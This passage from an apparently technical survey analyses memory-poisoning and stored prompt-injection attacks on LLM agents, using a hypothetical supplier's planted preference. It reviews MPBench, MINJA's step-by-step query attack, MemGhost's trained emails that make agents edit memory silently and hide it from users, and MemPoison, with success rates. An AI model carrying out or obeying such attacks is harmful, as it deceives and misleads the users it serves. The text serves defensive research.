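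*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes a related attack that plants false records of the agent's reasoning. The agent then acts as if it had already done a check that never took place. For instance, a false record that the assistant had verified Norrick's prices might lead it to skip the comparison. The attack requires write access to the memory.

An experiment by Xie and colleagues suggests that not everything stored as a user preference has great influence over the agent. They built 486 test cases in online shopping, travel and finance, and ran them with five models on an agent similar to OpenClaw. In the first session, the agent received a hostile request and could save something from it. The researchers then deleted the conversation, kept the stored files and memory, and gave the agent an ordinary request in a new session.

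Planted facts achieved the attacker's aim in 73.6% of all attempts, and attempts to change the agent's actions succeeded 35.5% of the time. Planted preferences succeeded only 6.8% of the time because, according to Xie and colleagues, they have to override criteria the agent already uses to make decisions, whereas the agent readily accepts a new fact as background knowledge. Norrick's claim might succeed more often than that, since the owner hasn't given the assistant any other rule for choosing a packaging supplier, but this is a guess. Still, the low figure shows that text does not gain the user's full authority just by being in memory.

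A RAG collection can also return text as a user's preference or an agent's experience if it indexes the user's messages or the agent's old task records. Srivastava and He call their agent's poisoned memory a RAG store.

### The agent can save its own output again

The agent in *MemoryGraft* adds a new record after each task it judges successful:

M ← M ∪ {(q, R)}

Here q is the request and R is the record of how the agent handled it. If a planted example influenced R, the new entry can contain the same unsafe step. The new entry comes from a task the agent did, and deleting the planted one does not remove it.

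*Zombie Agents* describes a more deliberate version, in which the planted text includes an instruction to revisit the hostile website in later sessions. On each visit the agent reads the text again, and its normal memory update can save it again. Dash and colleagues describe a similar risk in agents that revise their own skills. These agents treat any step that ran without an error as validated, so if a hostile step runs cleanly, later revisions build on it and may come to depend on it.

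Yang and colleagues call it persistence when a later session retrieves the original planted entry, and propagation when it retrieves a later copy or an entry that the system has since rewritten to include the planted text. Their benchmark, MemoryDojo, measures the two separately. It leaves retrieved memories out of the session record it sends for saving, so the system can't simply copy old entries back into the store, but planted text can still spread through the agent's responses and actions.

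The Norrick case shows why cleaning up can be hard. In April the assistant orders boxes from Norrick because of the false preference, then saves a true note, "Ordered boxes from Norrick, delivered on time." If the owner later deletes the false preference, the assistant may still order from Norrick again because of the note. Lin and colleagues describe a study of agents that learn new skills from old ones, in which removing the harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing everything derived from those skills recovered more of it, but not all.

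An agent's output can enter a document collection only if the collection is updated. *Spiral of Silence* (2024) simulates a RAG system whose answers are added to its own document collection, with no attacker involved. In the Morris-II attack, a hostile email instructs the assistant to reproduce the email's text in its output, so new messages can carry the text into other people's stores. The researchers tested this on 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that the test showed the attack was feasible, but that nobody had observed it spreading through public email systems.

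### The attacker can be absent

Once Norrick's sentence is in memory, Norrick doesn't need to take part in the April session. This is an important difference from an ordinary prompt injection, which has to be in the context window when it takes effect. Like memory, RAG lets an attacker plant text and leave, as in *PoisonedRAG*.

Xie and colleagues compare stored injections with stored cross-site scripting, an older attack on websites. An attacker posts a comment containing a script, the website saves the comment, and the script runs in the browser of anyone who later opens the page. The effect can come weeks after the injection, and the attacker doesn't need to know who the victim will be.

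A smaller difference applies to collections that regularly re-index the web. If Norrick removes the false claim from its page, the next update may remove it from the collection too, so Norrick has to leave the claim online for the attack to keep working. A memory note usually isn't updated when the page changes. Norrick could delete the claim in March, removing the evidence, and the note would still work in April. Collection updates can be slow, though. *ConfusedPilot* found that Copilot could present content from deleted documents because it worked from a cached index.

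### A difference of degree

Lin and colleagues argue that writable memory creates a "qualitatively different" threat, because poisoned entries persist, the agent's state changes over time, and contamination can spread. All three can also occur in some RAG systems. The table compares a collection that never changes, one that often takes in new material, and persistent memory.

| | Fixed collection | Frequently updated collection | Persistent memory |
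|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned text can return in many sessions | Yes | Yes, until an update removes it | Yes, until the user or system removes it |
| The agent writes entries during ordinary work | No | Usually not, as an indexing program adds them | Yes |
| Rewriting can remove the source | Rarely | Sometimes, if the system stores summaries | Often |
| Text returns as the user's preference or the agent's experience | No | Only if the system indexes personal messages or task records | Yes |
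| The agent's output can enter the store | No | Yes, if the system indexes that output | Yes |
| The attacker can be absent when the effect occurs | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Whether a store counts as persistent memory depends more on how it behaves than on what its vendor calls it. A help-desk bot that summarises its solved cases and later searches those summaries has nearly all the properties in the right-hand column, even if its developer describes it as RAG. An agent whose memory accepts only sentences that the user has typed and approved is closer to a fixed collection.

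### How many later sessions an attack affects

A simple formula can compare the two kinds of store. Let w be the chance that the planted text gets into the store. For each later session t, let r_t be the chance that the text enters the context, given that it was stored. Let a_t be the chance that the agent follows it, given that it entered the context. The chance that the attack affects session t is then:

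w × r_t × a_t

The expected number of affected sessions is the sum of these chances. Since w is the same in every term, it can come out of the sum:

E = w × Σ(r_t × a_t)

The formula assumes that the planted text can affect later sessions only through the store. It holds even if the sessions aren't independent, because expected values add either way.

As a hypothetical example, suppose w = 0.2, with r_t = 0.3 and a_t = 0.5 in each of 50 later sessions. The expected number is then 0.2 × 50 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

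This average combines two very different outcomes. In 80% of attempts, the system stores nothing and the attack affects no later session. In the other 20%, the attack affects an average of 7.5 later sessions. If those sessions are independent once the text is stored, the attack will almost certainly affect at least one of them, so the chance that an attempt affects any later session is also about 20%.

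Yang and colleagues report both kinds of result. "Behavioral reach" is the share of runs in which the attack affects at least one later session, here about 20%. "Task-level behavioral reach" is the share of all later sessions affected, here 1.5 out of 50, or 3%. Either figure alone could give a reader the wrong idea of the attack.

Xie and colleagues use the formula for a single later session, which multiplies the rates of writing, retrieval and action. In their shopping tests, GLM-5.1 saved the planted content in 37.0% of attempts. The saved content entered the later context in 93.3% of those cases, and the agent then always followed it, for an overall success rate of 34.6%. Llama-3.1-8B saved the content in 96.3% of attempts but followed it in 39.6% of the cases where it was later in context, for an overall rate of 28.4%. The overall rates are fairly close, but stricter limits on what is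 saved would protect the Llama agent far more than the GLM agent, which already rejects most attempts.

Both r_t and a_t can change over time. If the agent saves new copies and r_t doubles to 0.6 for the last 25 sessions, the expected number rises from 1.5 to 2.25. If the owner deletes the note and any copies after ten sessions, it falls to 0.3.

r_t and a_t can also depend on each other. A search may already return the Norrick note in most sessions about packaging, and loading it in a session about payroll will probably change nothing. If so, always-loaded memory raises r_t to 1 but lowers the average a_t, and the expected number stays below the 5 that a constant a_t would give. Always loading the note helps the attacker only in relevant sessions where a search would have missed it. Such misses may be common, since Xie and colleagues found that always-loaded content entered the context every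 time, while content the agent had to search for entered it about half the time.

The same formula applies to a poisoned document. Zou and colleagues put the texts in the collection themselves, so w = 1. If r_t and a_t stay at 0.3 and 0.5, the expected number of affected sessions out of 50 is 7.5, five times the figure for memory. If the attacker has only a 20% chance of getting the document into the collection, the expected number falls to 1.5, the same as for memory.

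A shared collection can also reach more people. If 20 employees each run 50 sessions with the poisoned handbook, the expected number at w = 1 is 150. A note in the owner's personal memory affects only the owner's sessions, although some agents share memory between users, which removes this difference. The handbook is probably the better target for an attacker who can edit it. Memory is attractive to the many outsiders who can't edit the handbook but can publish a web page.

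### Whether this is still prompt injection

Researchers disagree about how to classify attacks on memory. Xie and colleagues treat them as prompt injection that the system stores. They classify injections by how the text arrives (directly from a user or indirectly through outside content) and by how long its influence lasts (one session or several). In this view, "memory poisoning" refers to the place the attacker corrupts and "cross-session stored prompt injection" to the whole process from planting the text to its later effect, and the same attack can be both.

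Dash and colleagues call memory poisoning "fundamentally different" from prompt injection. They argue that a prompt injection contains an explicit command, so a defender can usually recognise the hostile intent in the text, whereas a poisoned memory may look like an ordinary fact, policy or past success, and the agent saves it because it seems useful.

This describes Norrick's claim well, but it doesn't fit all of Dash and colleagues' categories. Two of their six classes of attack use explicit or conditional commands to make the agent save something, and those are prompt injections on almost any definition. False claims without commands can also mislead an agent within a single session, as Choi and colleagues showed with forged data. Dash and colleagues' distinction is therefore mainly between commands and plausible claims, and either can take effect immediately or later.

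*PoisonedRAG* drew the same distinction before agent memory was a major concern. It separated its attack from prompt injection partly because injected instructions are easier to detect than ordinary-looking false text. Xie and colleagues' broad use of "prompt injection" is a weakness because their most successful attacks planted false facts, which need not contain any instructions.

Terminology varies across other sources. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) uses persistence and spread to classify prompt injections. The security organisation OWASP has a separate entry for "Memory & Context Poisoning" in its list of risks for AI agents. Yet in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), the entry's co-lead calls a flaw in Claude Code "persistent prompt injection".

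The choice of name matters most for testing and defence. A developer who regards memory poisoning as ordinary prompt injection may assume that existing tests cover it. But Xie and colleagues and Dash and colleagues both point out that widely used benchmarks such as AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure harm within a single session. An agent could pass them by ignoring a planted request at first, yet still save it for later. A developer who regards memory poisoning as an entirely separate problem, however, may overlook that both attacks exploit the model's lack of a fixed boundary between data and instructions.

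The two groups mostly agree on defences. Dash and colleagues want them where the agent writes to memory, not only where text enters the context. Xie and colleagues also want controls on what the system saves, when it loads stored text, and how much influence that text has. They tested four prompt-injection detectors, which flagged between 0.0% and 14.8% of the hostile content when it first arrived, and between 0.4% and 36.2% when the stored content came back in a later session.

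## Experiments on getting outside text written into memory

If the assistant never saves Norrick's claim (w = 0 in the formula w × r_t × a_t), the claim can't reach the April session through memory. Experimenters have reported write rates from 0% to 100%, but a rate means little unless the reader knows who could talk to the agent, what software chose the text to save, and how much was already in the store.

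Dash and colleagues ran the broadest tests. Their benchmark, MPBench, sends planted text through the routes that two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, use to write to memory.

### Four write channels

Dash and colleagues call these routes write channels. They distinguish them by what starts a write and what determines the saved content.

| Write channel | What starts the write | What determines the content | How Norrick could use it |
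|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | An instruction to remember something | The instruction itself | The page tells the assistant to remember that the owner prefers Norrick |
| Standing policy in the system prompt | Any text the agent reads while it works | The model's judgement of what fits the policy | The page states the preference as a fact, and the model judges it worth keeping |
| Compaction | A full context window or the end of a session | The compaction prompt and the model's summary | The page repeats the claim, and the summary includes it |
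| Experience to procedure | A new workflow, a recovery from an error, a user's correction or a successful task | The model's judgement that the steps are reusable | The assistant follows a step that leads to Norrick, then saves all the steps as a skill |

In the explicit-instruction channel, the agent saves what the text tells it to, without further reasoning. In the other three channels, the model infers what to keep, so the attacker has to guess what will look important or useful. But the attacker has less to hide, because the text doesn't need to contain a command.

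Dash and colleagues assign each write to a channel based on what started it, even when the result looks the same. If the owner asks the agent to turn a finished task into a skill, they count the write as an explicit instruction. It belongs to the experience-to-procedure channel only if the agent decides on its own to save the task. Hermes saves tasks on its own, but OpenClaw doesn't.

### Nine vulnerabilities

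Dash and colleagues list nine vulnerabilities that let an outsider use these channels. Two are in the model:

- It has no fixed boundary between instructions and data, so a command on Norrick's page can pass for the owner's.
- It can't reliably tell which source each statement in a crowded context window came from, so it may treat Norrick's claim as something the owner said.

Two are in the prompts that developers write:

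- The policy on what to save is often vague. OpenClaw's prompt, for instance, used criteria such as relevance and importance, which a false preference can easily meet.
- Compaction prompts typically don't tell the model to separate trusted from untrusted sources.

The other five are in the surrounding system:

- Nothing checks an entry between the model's decision to save it and the store.
- Text from all sources shares one context window.
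- Outside text uses up space in that window, so an attacker can choose a length that sets off compaction while the hostile text is still there to be summarised.
- Nothing inspects a new skill before the agent saves it.
- Agents that revise their own skills can build later versions around a hostile step.

These nine vulnerabilities overlap. Dash and colleagues describe the missing check on skills as structurally the same as the missing check on other entries, but with a more powerful target. The shared context window also makes it hard for the model to attribute statements to sources. The list comes from an analysis of how agents work, and MPBench doesn't remove the vulnerabilities one at a time, so it can't measure how much each contributes.

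### How MPBench works

The attacker in MPBench is in much the same position as Norrick. The attacker can place text where the agent will read it, but can't see or edit the memory, pose as the user or find out which model the agent runs on.

MPBench has 3,240 attack cases in six classes. Five classes have 600 cases each, and the sixth, which plants a hostile step in a skill, has 240 and applies only to Hermes. Llama 3.1 70B generated the cases from templates, and they cover seven areas of work, including email, web browsing, calendars and files. Both agents ran on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with their default prompts and memory settings.

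Each case has two sessions. In the first, the agent does a task that involves the planted text. A language model judge then checks the memory store for the planted instruction or a paraphrase of it. In the second session, the user makes a related request, and the judge checks whether the agent's response follows the planted instruction.

Dash and colleagues call the result of the second session the "retrieval success rate", or RSR, but it measures influence on behaviour and not retrieval. They define it as:

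RSR = (cases where the later response follows the planted text) / (cases where the agent saved it)

An agent scores zero whether it never retrieves the entry or retrieves it and ignores it. RSR therefore measures how often agents act on the entry across all cases where the write succeeded, including those where the entry never reached the later context.

| Attack | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: followed later, if saved | Hermes: saved | Hermes: followed later, if saved |
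|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command to save | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| Command to save once the user says something like "yes" | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| Claim repeated so that compaction keeps it | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| Plausible false fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
| False record of a past success | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
| Hostile step saved in a skill | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% |
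| Average | 34.25% | 17.40% | 66.67% | 64.70% |

Norrick's claim is a plausible false fact. OpenClaw saved such facts in about 50 of 600 cases and later followed about 3 of them. Hermes saved about 387 and later followed about 163.

The averages understate the difference between the agents because each covers only one of the two steps. Multiplying the two rates for each attack gives the share of all cases in which the agent both saved the planted text and later followed it. Across the five classes that both agents faced, this share averages about 5% for OpenClaw and 44% for Hermes.

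Dash and colleagues report that attacks with recognisable commands worked better on OpenClaw than attacks that looked like ordinary content. Their results only partly support this, because OpenClaw saved more false records of success than explicit commands. It was most vulnerable to commands that took effect only after the user said something like "yes". It may have treated the reply as permission to save, but the benchmark doesn't test this.

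### Why Hermes saved and followed more

Since both agents ran on the same model, the difference probably comes from the software around it. Dash and colleagues point to Hermes's write policy, which is far more permissive than OpenClaw's, and to its compaction threshold of 2,200 characters, which a few paragraphs of outside text can reach. Hermes also puts its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw, by their account, retrieves memory only when the agent calls a search tool. Hermes's automatic loading could explain why planted text had more influence later, but not why Hermes saved more.

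The results fit the explanation about write policy. The gap in write rates is widest for plausible false facts, where the agent has to judge what is worth keeping, and narrowest for commands that wait for a "yes". But Dash and colleagues compared two complete agents without changing one setting at a time, so they couldn't measure how much the policy, the threshold or the loading method contributed.

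The paper's account of OpenClaw also conflicts with OpenClaw's documentation, which says that MEMORY.md and USER.md load at the start of a session. The tested version may have worked differently, or most planted entries may have ended up in daily notes that the agent had to search. Either would help explain OpenClaw's low RSR, but a planted entry in a file that always loads could still do harm.

For email, Slack and web browsing, MPBench puts the planted text next to the user's request instead of having the agent fetch it. The text is labelled as external data, and the agent is told to treat it as untrusted. The label could lower the write rate, while supplying the text directly could raise it, since the agent might otherwise never open the page. The rates also come from a single model, which is well behind the strongest current ones. In Xie and colleagues' shopping tests, write rates varied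 widely between models on the same agent, so MPBench's results could be very different with another model.

### Poisoning a memory shared with other users

An earlier attack, MINJA, lets an ordinary user poison a memory shared with other people. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* because previous attacks, such as AgentPoison, mostly assumed that the attacker could edit the memory directly.

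MINJA targets agents that save each query along with the reasoning that answered it and, like the agent in *MemoryGraft*, reuse similar records as worked examples. The attacker can only send queries and see the answers. In one medical test, the aim was to make the agent answer questions about patient A with patient B's data. It works in four steps:

1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about patient A and adds a claim that A's data is now stored under patient B.
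2. The agent repeats the claim in its reasoning, looks up patient B and saves the query with that reasoning.
3. The attacker repeats the query with less and less of the added claim. The agent retrieves its own earlier records as examples, so it keeps switching patients with less prompting.
4. Eventually the query contains no false claim, but the saved reasoning still switches patients. A doctor's question about patient A can then retrieve this record, and the agent may copy the mistake.

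Norrick could try something similar if several businesses shared one purchasing assistant. A Norrick employee with an account could teach the assistant to answer questions about a rival's boxes with information about Norrick's instead. Dong and colleagues tested this kind of attack on a shopping agent, redirecting queries for one product to another.

The MINJA experiments covered a shopping agent, a health-record agent and a question-answering agent, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of attack queries produced the reasoning the attacker intended, and the agents later followed that reasoning on 76.8% of the victims' queries. The rate for victims' queries ranged from 57.0% on one health-record database, MIMIC-III, to 98.9% for the shopping agent on GPT-4o.

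The 98.2% is not comparable to a write rate for an agent that selects what to save. The health-record and question-answering agents saved every record automatically. The shopping agent kept only queries it had carried out correctly, but it relied on user feedback to identify them, and during the attack that feedback came from the attacker. The memories also started with four records or none, and ordinary users then added only 30 or 50 harmless queries for each attack.

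In tests by Dong and colleagues, a fuller memory sometimes made the attack much less successful. When they raised the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on MIMIC-III fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. It fell only from 95.6% to 88.9% on another health-record database and barely changed on the shopping agent. They suggest the drop was larger on MIMIC-III because its questions are short and similar from patient to patient, which makes the planted records harder for the search to find.

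### The challenge to MINJA's results

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, argue that MINJA's original tests were too favourable to the attacker. They used one pair of patients and one question, about the length of a stay in intensive care, with 50 wordings of the false claim. Before each attack, the memory was either empty or held six correct records, two of them about the victim.

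| | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success with an empty memory | 62% | 52.94% |
| With six correct records, retrieving three | 6.67% | 0% |
| With six correct records, retrieving ten | 38% | 27.27% |

Sunil and colleagues conclude that attacks of this kind will be much harder in a hospital system with millions of records. They also found that raising the number of attack queries from two to four made no significant difference.

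Sunil and colleagues' results suggest that MINJA's high rates depend on a nearly empty store, but they don't show that a full one is safe. Dong and colleagues used 10 or 15 attack questions for each victim, each repeated with a progressively shorter claim. Sunil and colleagues also ranked records mainly by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, whereas Dong and colleagues used embeddings to compare meaning. Each extra character in a planted query increases its edit distance, so the correct records about the victim had an advantage. Whether the attack works depends on how many harmless records rank above the planted one, which depends on the search method as well as the size of the store.

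The reported "injection success rate" is also hard to interpret. For GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose from 26% to 100% when the agent retrieved ten records instead of three. Retrieving more records can't change how many the agent saved earlier, so the rate must at least partly measure retrieval. For Llama, it stayed above 93% even when the attack almost never succeeded. Sunil and colleagues think the correct examples outweighed the planted ones in those cases. Their study therefore provides more evidence about how agents retrieve and use memories than about how text gets written into memory.

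### One email to a personal agent

MINJA works on one person's memory only if the attacker gets into that person's account. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies an outsider who sends a single email to someone whose agent reads their inbox. The attacker doesn't know which model the agent uses or what is in its memory, and gets no feedback. The paper's attack, MemGhost, is meant to make the agent edit its own memory without telling the user.

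The attacker can practise beforehand on an imitation of the victim's agent. Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model to write the emails, rewarding it when the imitation agent saved the planted memory and didn't reveal this in its reply. By default, an entry in an always-loaded file earned five times as much credit as a similar entry in searched memory, because the agent might never retrieve an entry it has to search for.

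The researchers tested the emails on 56 cases not used for training. Each inbox also contained harmless emails. In some runs the user asked the agent to check the inbox, and in others the agent checked it on a schedule. Full success required the agent to save the planted memory, reveal nothing in its visible reply, and act on the memory in a new session.

When OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 checked the inbox on a schedule, it saved the planted memory in 96.4% of cases, and the attack fully succeeded in 87.5%. When the user asked for the check, the attack fully succeeded in 75.0% of cases. Zhang and colleagues built another agent with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The attack fully succeeded against that agent in 71.4% of cases when the check was scheduled and 48.2% when the user asked for it.

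Standard handwritten injections had a write rate of 0% on both setups. Some worked well on cheaper models, and a simple instruction to save the text silently fully succeeded in 78.6% of scheduled checks with Grok 4.1 Fast. An agent can therefore pass every test that uses standard injections and still be vulnerable to an attacker who practises first.

MemGhost also worked against a different kind of memory. Zhang and colleagues turned off the agents' memory files and used Mem0 instead. Although the emails came from a model trained against file-based memory, full success during scheduled checks was 85.7% for both OpenClaw and Hermes.

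These rates are much higher than OpenClaw's in MPBench. The model was stronger and the attacker had practised, but the choice of cases also matters. Zhang and colleagues inserted each of 200 candidate false memories directly into OpenClaw running GPT-5.4 and kept only the 108 that produced the intended behaviour. So the 87.5% applies only to memories already known to work once stored. If every rejected candidate would also have failed by email, the rate across all 200 would be about 47%.

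Hiding the write was the weakest part of the attack. When the user's request also asked the agent to report what it had checked and done, full success fell to 1.8% for OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and 23.2% for the Sonnet 4.6 agent. But OpenClaw still saved the planted memory in 67.9% of cases, so the user would have had to notice the report and delete the entry. A user who isn't present for a scheduled check can't ask for such a report while it runs. MiniMax-M2.5 often revealed the attack without being asked, because its reasoning appeared in its replies.

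Zhang and colleagues started each run with a clean workspace and didn't model spam filters or weeks of continuous use. A fuller memory store weakened MINJA on MIMIC-III, but it might not weaken this attack, because an entry in an always-loaded file doesn't have to outrank others in a search. A length limit could still cut the entry off, or the agent could later edit it out.

### Memory that selects and rewrites

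*MemPoison* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) tested whether attacks survive when a memory system selects and rewrites text before saving it. The tests covered A-MEM, Mem0 and LangMem (a memory component for applications built with LangChain). Each memory store began with 2,000 harmless entries, far more than in the MINJA studies.

Older attacks did badly. With Mem0, MINJA made the agent give the attacker's answer to at most 14% of test queries, and AgentPoison did so for at most 2%. AgentPoison succeeded on 43% to 72% of queries when the system stored text unchanged. It needs a trigger, a string that later appears in a query and causes the search to return the planted entry. The extraction step often dropped the trigger, reworded it or stored it separately from the false content. It also broke up MINJA's chains of reasoning. The comparison may be unfair to MINJA, though, because the standard setup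 planted one entry in a single turn, while MINJA relies on building up many entries.

The new attack, also called MemPoison, links the trigger and the false content in one coherent statement, so the extraction step tends to keep them together. The trigger resembles a name, and rewriting usually preserves names. Across the three memory systems, 91% to 100% of attempts stored both parts, and the agents followed the planted content on 77% to 95% of later queries that contained the trigger.

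Norrick wouldn't need a trigger, because a request for quotes on boxes is already similar to a note about a packaging supplier, so a control test without a trigger is closer to its case. The same three systems saved the false content in 87% to 100% of those attempts, so selection did little to keep it out. But the text arrived in conversation, as if a user had said it, and a system might be more reluctant to save the same statement from a supplier's page. The search never returned the saved content as its top result, probably because the test questions were about something else.

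A further test on Hermes suggests that the attack's success depends on which model writes to memory. In Hermes, the model that talks to the user also decides what to save. With Claude Opus 4.6, the write rate was 20% and the attack succeeded 12% of the time. With GPT-5.4, the rates were 83% and 71%, and four other models saved the planted content every time. But when Opus 4.6 only answered questions and a separate memory system did the writing, the write rate was 92% and the attack succeeded 88% of the time.

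Wang and colleagues infer that safety training helps more when a model chooses what to save than when it uses what it has retrieved. The two setups also differed in other ways, so the evidence is only suggestive. Still, a careful model may give an agent's owner little protection if a different model in a separate service writes the memory.

### What the attackers could do

The four attacks depend on different kinds of access, and each test leaves out something that a deployed system would have.

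| Attack or benchmark | How the attacker reaches the agent | What the attack depends on | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPBench | Text in content the agent reads | The agent's write policy, compaction or skill creation | Other models, and real delivery for email, Slack and web pages |
| MINJA | Queries from an ordinary user | A memory that all users share and little selection before saving | Long histories of genuine use |
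| MemGhost | One email | An agent that reads the inbox and can edit its memory, and an imitation to practise on | Spam filters and weeks of use |
| MemPoison | Conversation with the agent | A shared memory or a route through outside content, and a trigger in a later query | Long tasks with many tools |

MPBench and MemGhost are closest to Norrick's position. Wang and colleagues argue that a web page or email could also carry their planted text, but their tests through conversation don't measure how often an agent would save it from either source. They also expect the trigger to work less well when a search combines embeddings with keywords, as OpenClaw's does.

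*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) questions whether an earlier attack through tool inputs would work outside the laboratory. The attack only works if the agent stores the same text hundreds of times, so a memory system that removes duplicates would stop it. The EvoBreak attack, described in *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026), instead uses several tasks and saved experiences that each look harmless by themselves. A check that examines one entry at a time could easily miss it.

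All these experiments also make sure that the planted text reaches the agent. On the open web, the write rate for each attempt has two parts:

w = e × s

Here e is the chance that the agent reads the text, and s is the chance that it saves the text after reading it. The experiments mostly estimate s. MemGhost's attacker can raise e by choosing a victim and sending an email, though a spam filter may block it. Norrick has to wait for an assistant to open its page. Suppose only 1 in 100 assistants ever opens it, and those that do save the claim at Hermes's rate for plausible false facts, 64.50%. Then w is only about 0.6%, but among 10,000 businesses with such an assistant, about 65 would have the false preference in memory, and Norrick would have written it only once.

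## Experiments on how stored text is transformed and retrieved

Once the claim about Norrick is in memory, it has to persist through the system's rewriting and be retrieved when the owner asks for quotes in April. MemoryDojo, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, tracks planted text through these steps in five memory systems.

### How MemoryDojo works

MemoryDojo has 155 trajectories, each a series of tasks that an agent does one per session, keeping the same memory throughout. The tasks come from AgentDojo and cover office work, travel, banking and Slack messages. In 93 trajectories, all the tasks come from a single area. Another 31 mix the four areas, and the last 31 repeat the mixed tasks with a memory that already holds many harmless conversations.

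The attacker's only action in each run is to add text to one tool result, usually in the first session. The attacker has a fixed goal in each area, such as making the agent transfer $10 to a certain account or recommend a certain hotel. Later sessions contain only ordinary requests, so the text can influence them only through memory. The main tests used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, both as the agent and inside the memory systems.

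After the system saves the session, a language model judge looks for the planted text in the store and classifies what it finds. For "User prefers Norrick for packaging", the categories would work like this:

- **Exact:** the store contains the sentence word for word.
- **Transformed:** the store keeps the meaning in other words, such as "Preferred packaging vendor: Norrick".
- **Fragmented:** the store keeps only part of the meaning, such as "Norrick supplies packaging".

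All three count as stored, and the judge uses the same categories for retrieved text. The storage rate may overstate the danger, since the fragment about Norrick is true and probably harmless.

### How the five systems represent text

| System | What it stores | What it supplies to a later session |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | A note for each session, with metadata and links to related notes | Up to 5 notes, including linked ones |
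| Graphiti | Each session as an "episode", plus the entities and relations it extracts | Up to 10 relations |
| Letta | Conversation history, an archive and a small core memory | The whole core, plus up to 5 results from each search |
| Mem0 | Facts that a language model extracts from the session | Up to 20 facts |
| Memora | Extracted facts, search cues and the original episodes | Facts from a search that starts with a limit of 10, plus linked episodes |

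A-MEM would probably keep Norrick's sentence inside a long note about delivery terms. Mem0 might turn it into a separate fact or leave it out. Letta could put it in the archive or in the core memory, which is always loaded.

Yang and colleagues tested the 93 single-area trajectories first, with planted text that they had not adapted to any memory system.

| System | Stored the text (share of runs) | Retrieved it (share of later tasks) | Acted on it (share of later tasks) | Acted on it at least once (share of runs) |
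|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.92% | 89.84% | 21.02% | 45.70% |
| Graphiti | 98.39% | 33.43% | 7.76% | 24.73% |
| Letta | 98.92% | 64.88% | 15.30% | 16.67% |
| Mem0 | 60.75% | 56.70% | 7.90% | 14.52% |
| Memora | 97.85% | 86.18% | 20.38% | 38.71% |

The retrieval and action rates cover all later tasks, including those in runs that stored nothing.

Four systems stored the text almost every time, so retrieval, rather than storage, can explain why their action rates differ. When the text reached the context, the agent acted on it in 23.21% to 23.65% of tasks with all four systems. It had followed the same text about as often when it first read it in the tool result, in 23.12% to 25.27% of runs. With these systems, being in memory mainly gave the text more chances to influence the agent, without making it noticeably more persuasive.

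When Mem0 lost the planted text, it had usually failed to store it. Yang and colleagues suggest that its fact extraction may have left out the instruction. When Mem0 did store the text, it usually retrieved it. Dividing 56.70% by 60.75% gives a retrieval rate of about 93% for those runs, but this is a rough estimate because the runs differ in length.

With Letta, the agent acted on the text in almost as large a share of tasks as of runs. This suggests that an attack that worked once kept working, as it would if the text had entered core memory.

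The high retrieval rates partly reflect how little was in memory. A-MEM writes one note per session, and each search can return up to five notes. In 413 of the 709 later tasks, the store held five or fewer notes, so a search could have returned all of them.

### Text that is stored but not returned

In one banking run with Graphiti, Yang and colleagues found the planted text word for word in the stored episode, which the benchmark correctly counted as storage. But Graphiti's search returned relations, not episodes. The relations it returned for the later request left out the planted instruction, so it never reached the agent.

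The same could happen to Norrick's claim. Graphiti might keep the whole supplier comparison as an episode but extract only relations about delivery times, which would protect the owner. If it did extract a "prefers" relation between the owner and Norrick, a search could return the claim without the episode that showed its source, which would hide the deception.

Memora can produce the opposite result by retrieving an episode that its search missed. In another run, the search returned 12 facts but not the episode with the planted text. Memora then followed links from the facts to seven episodes, including that one.

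### The effect of format alone

MemoryDojo compares complete systems, which differ in how they write, search and limit results, so it can't isolate the effect of format. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) came closer by storing the same attacks in three formats with the same search method. Their benchmark, MemPoison, is unrelated to another group's attack of the same name.

The experiments used 1,227 cases and ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The search ranked memory entries by the words they shared with the request and returned the top three. Without defences, the test system accepted every planted entry, so the rates below cover only retrieval and action.

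| Format | What the system stored | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Chunks | Each message as a separate record | 67.91% |
| Facts | Each sentence as a separate record | 56.58% |
| Layered notes | Original messages, notes about them and a summary | 63.14% |

Splitting messages into facts helped modestly because a search might return one sentence of the attack without the rest. It would help even less with Norrick, whose claim fits in a single sentence.

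The source of the text mattered even less. Attacks succeeded in 60.56% of cases when the text came from the user, 63.82% when it came from a tool and 63.85% when it came from another agent. Gao and colleagues conclude that outside sources are the more critical attack surface, but a gap of about three points is weak support for that. The rates may be similar because the source of a stored sentence has little effect on how models use it.

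### Persistence and propagation

Yang and colleagues measured persistence, meaning retrieval of the original entry, separately from propagation, meaning retrieval of a later copy or rewritten entry. They counted only tasks in which the agent retrieved the text.

In the runs with unadapted text, the share of these tasks in which the original entry was the only source ranged from 60.28% with A-MEM to 81.86% with Graphiti. Later copies were the only source in 0.87% of tasks with Mem0 to 8.01% with A-MEM. The systems retrieved the original and a copy together in 12.66% to 31.71% of tasks.

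For A-MEM, these figures mean that nearly 40% of the tasks that retrieved the planted text retrieved at least one later copy. Deleting the original would have left those copies in place. The benchmark may also miss indirect effects that don't repeat the planted text, such as a true note about an order from Norrick.

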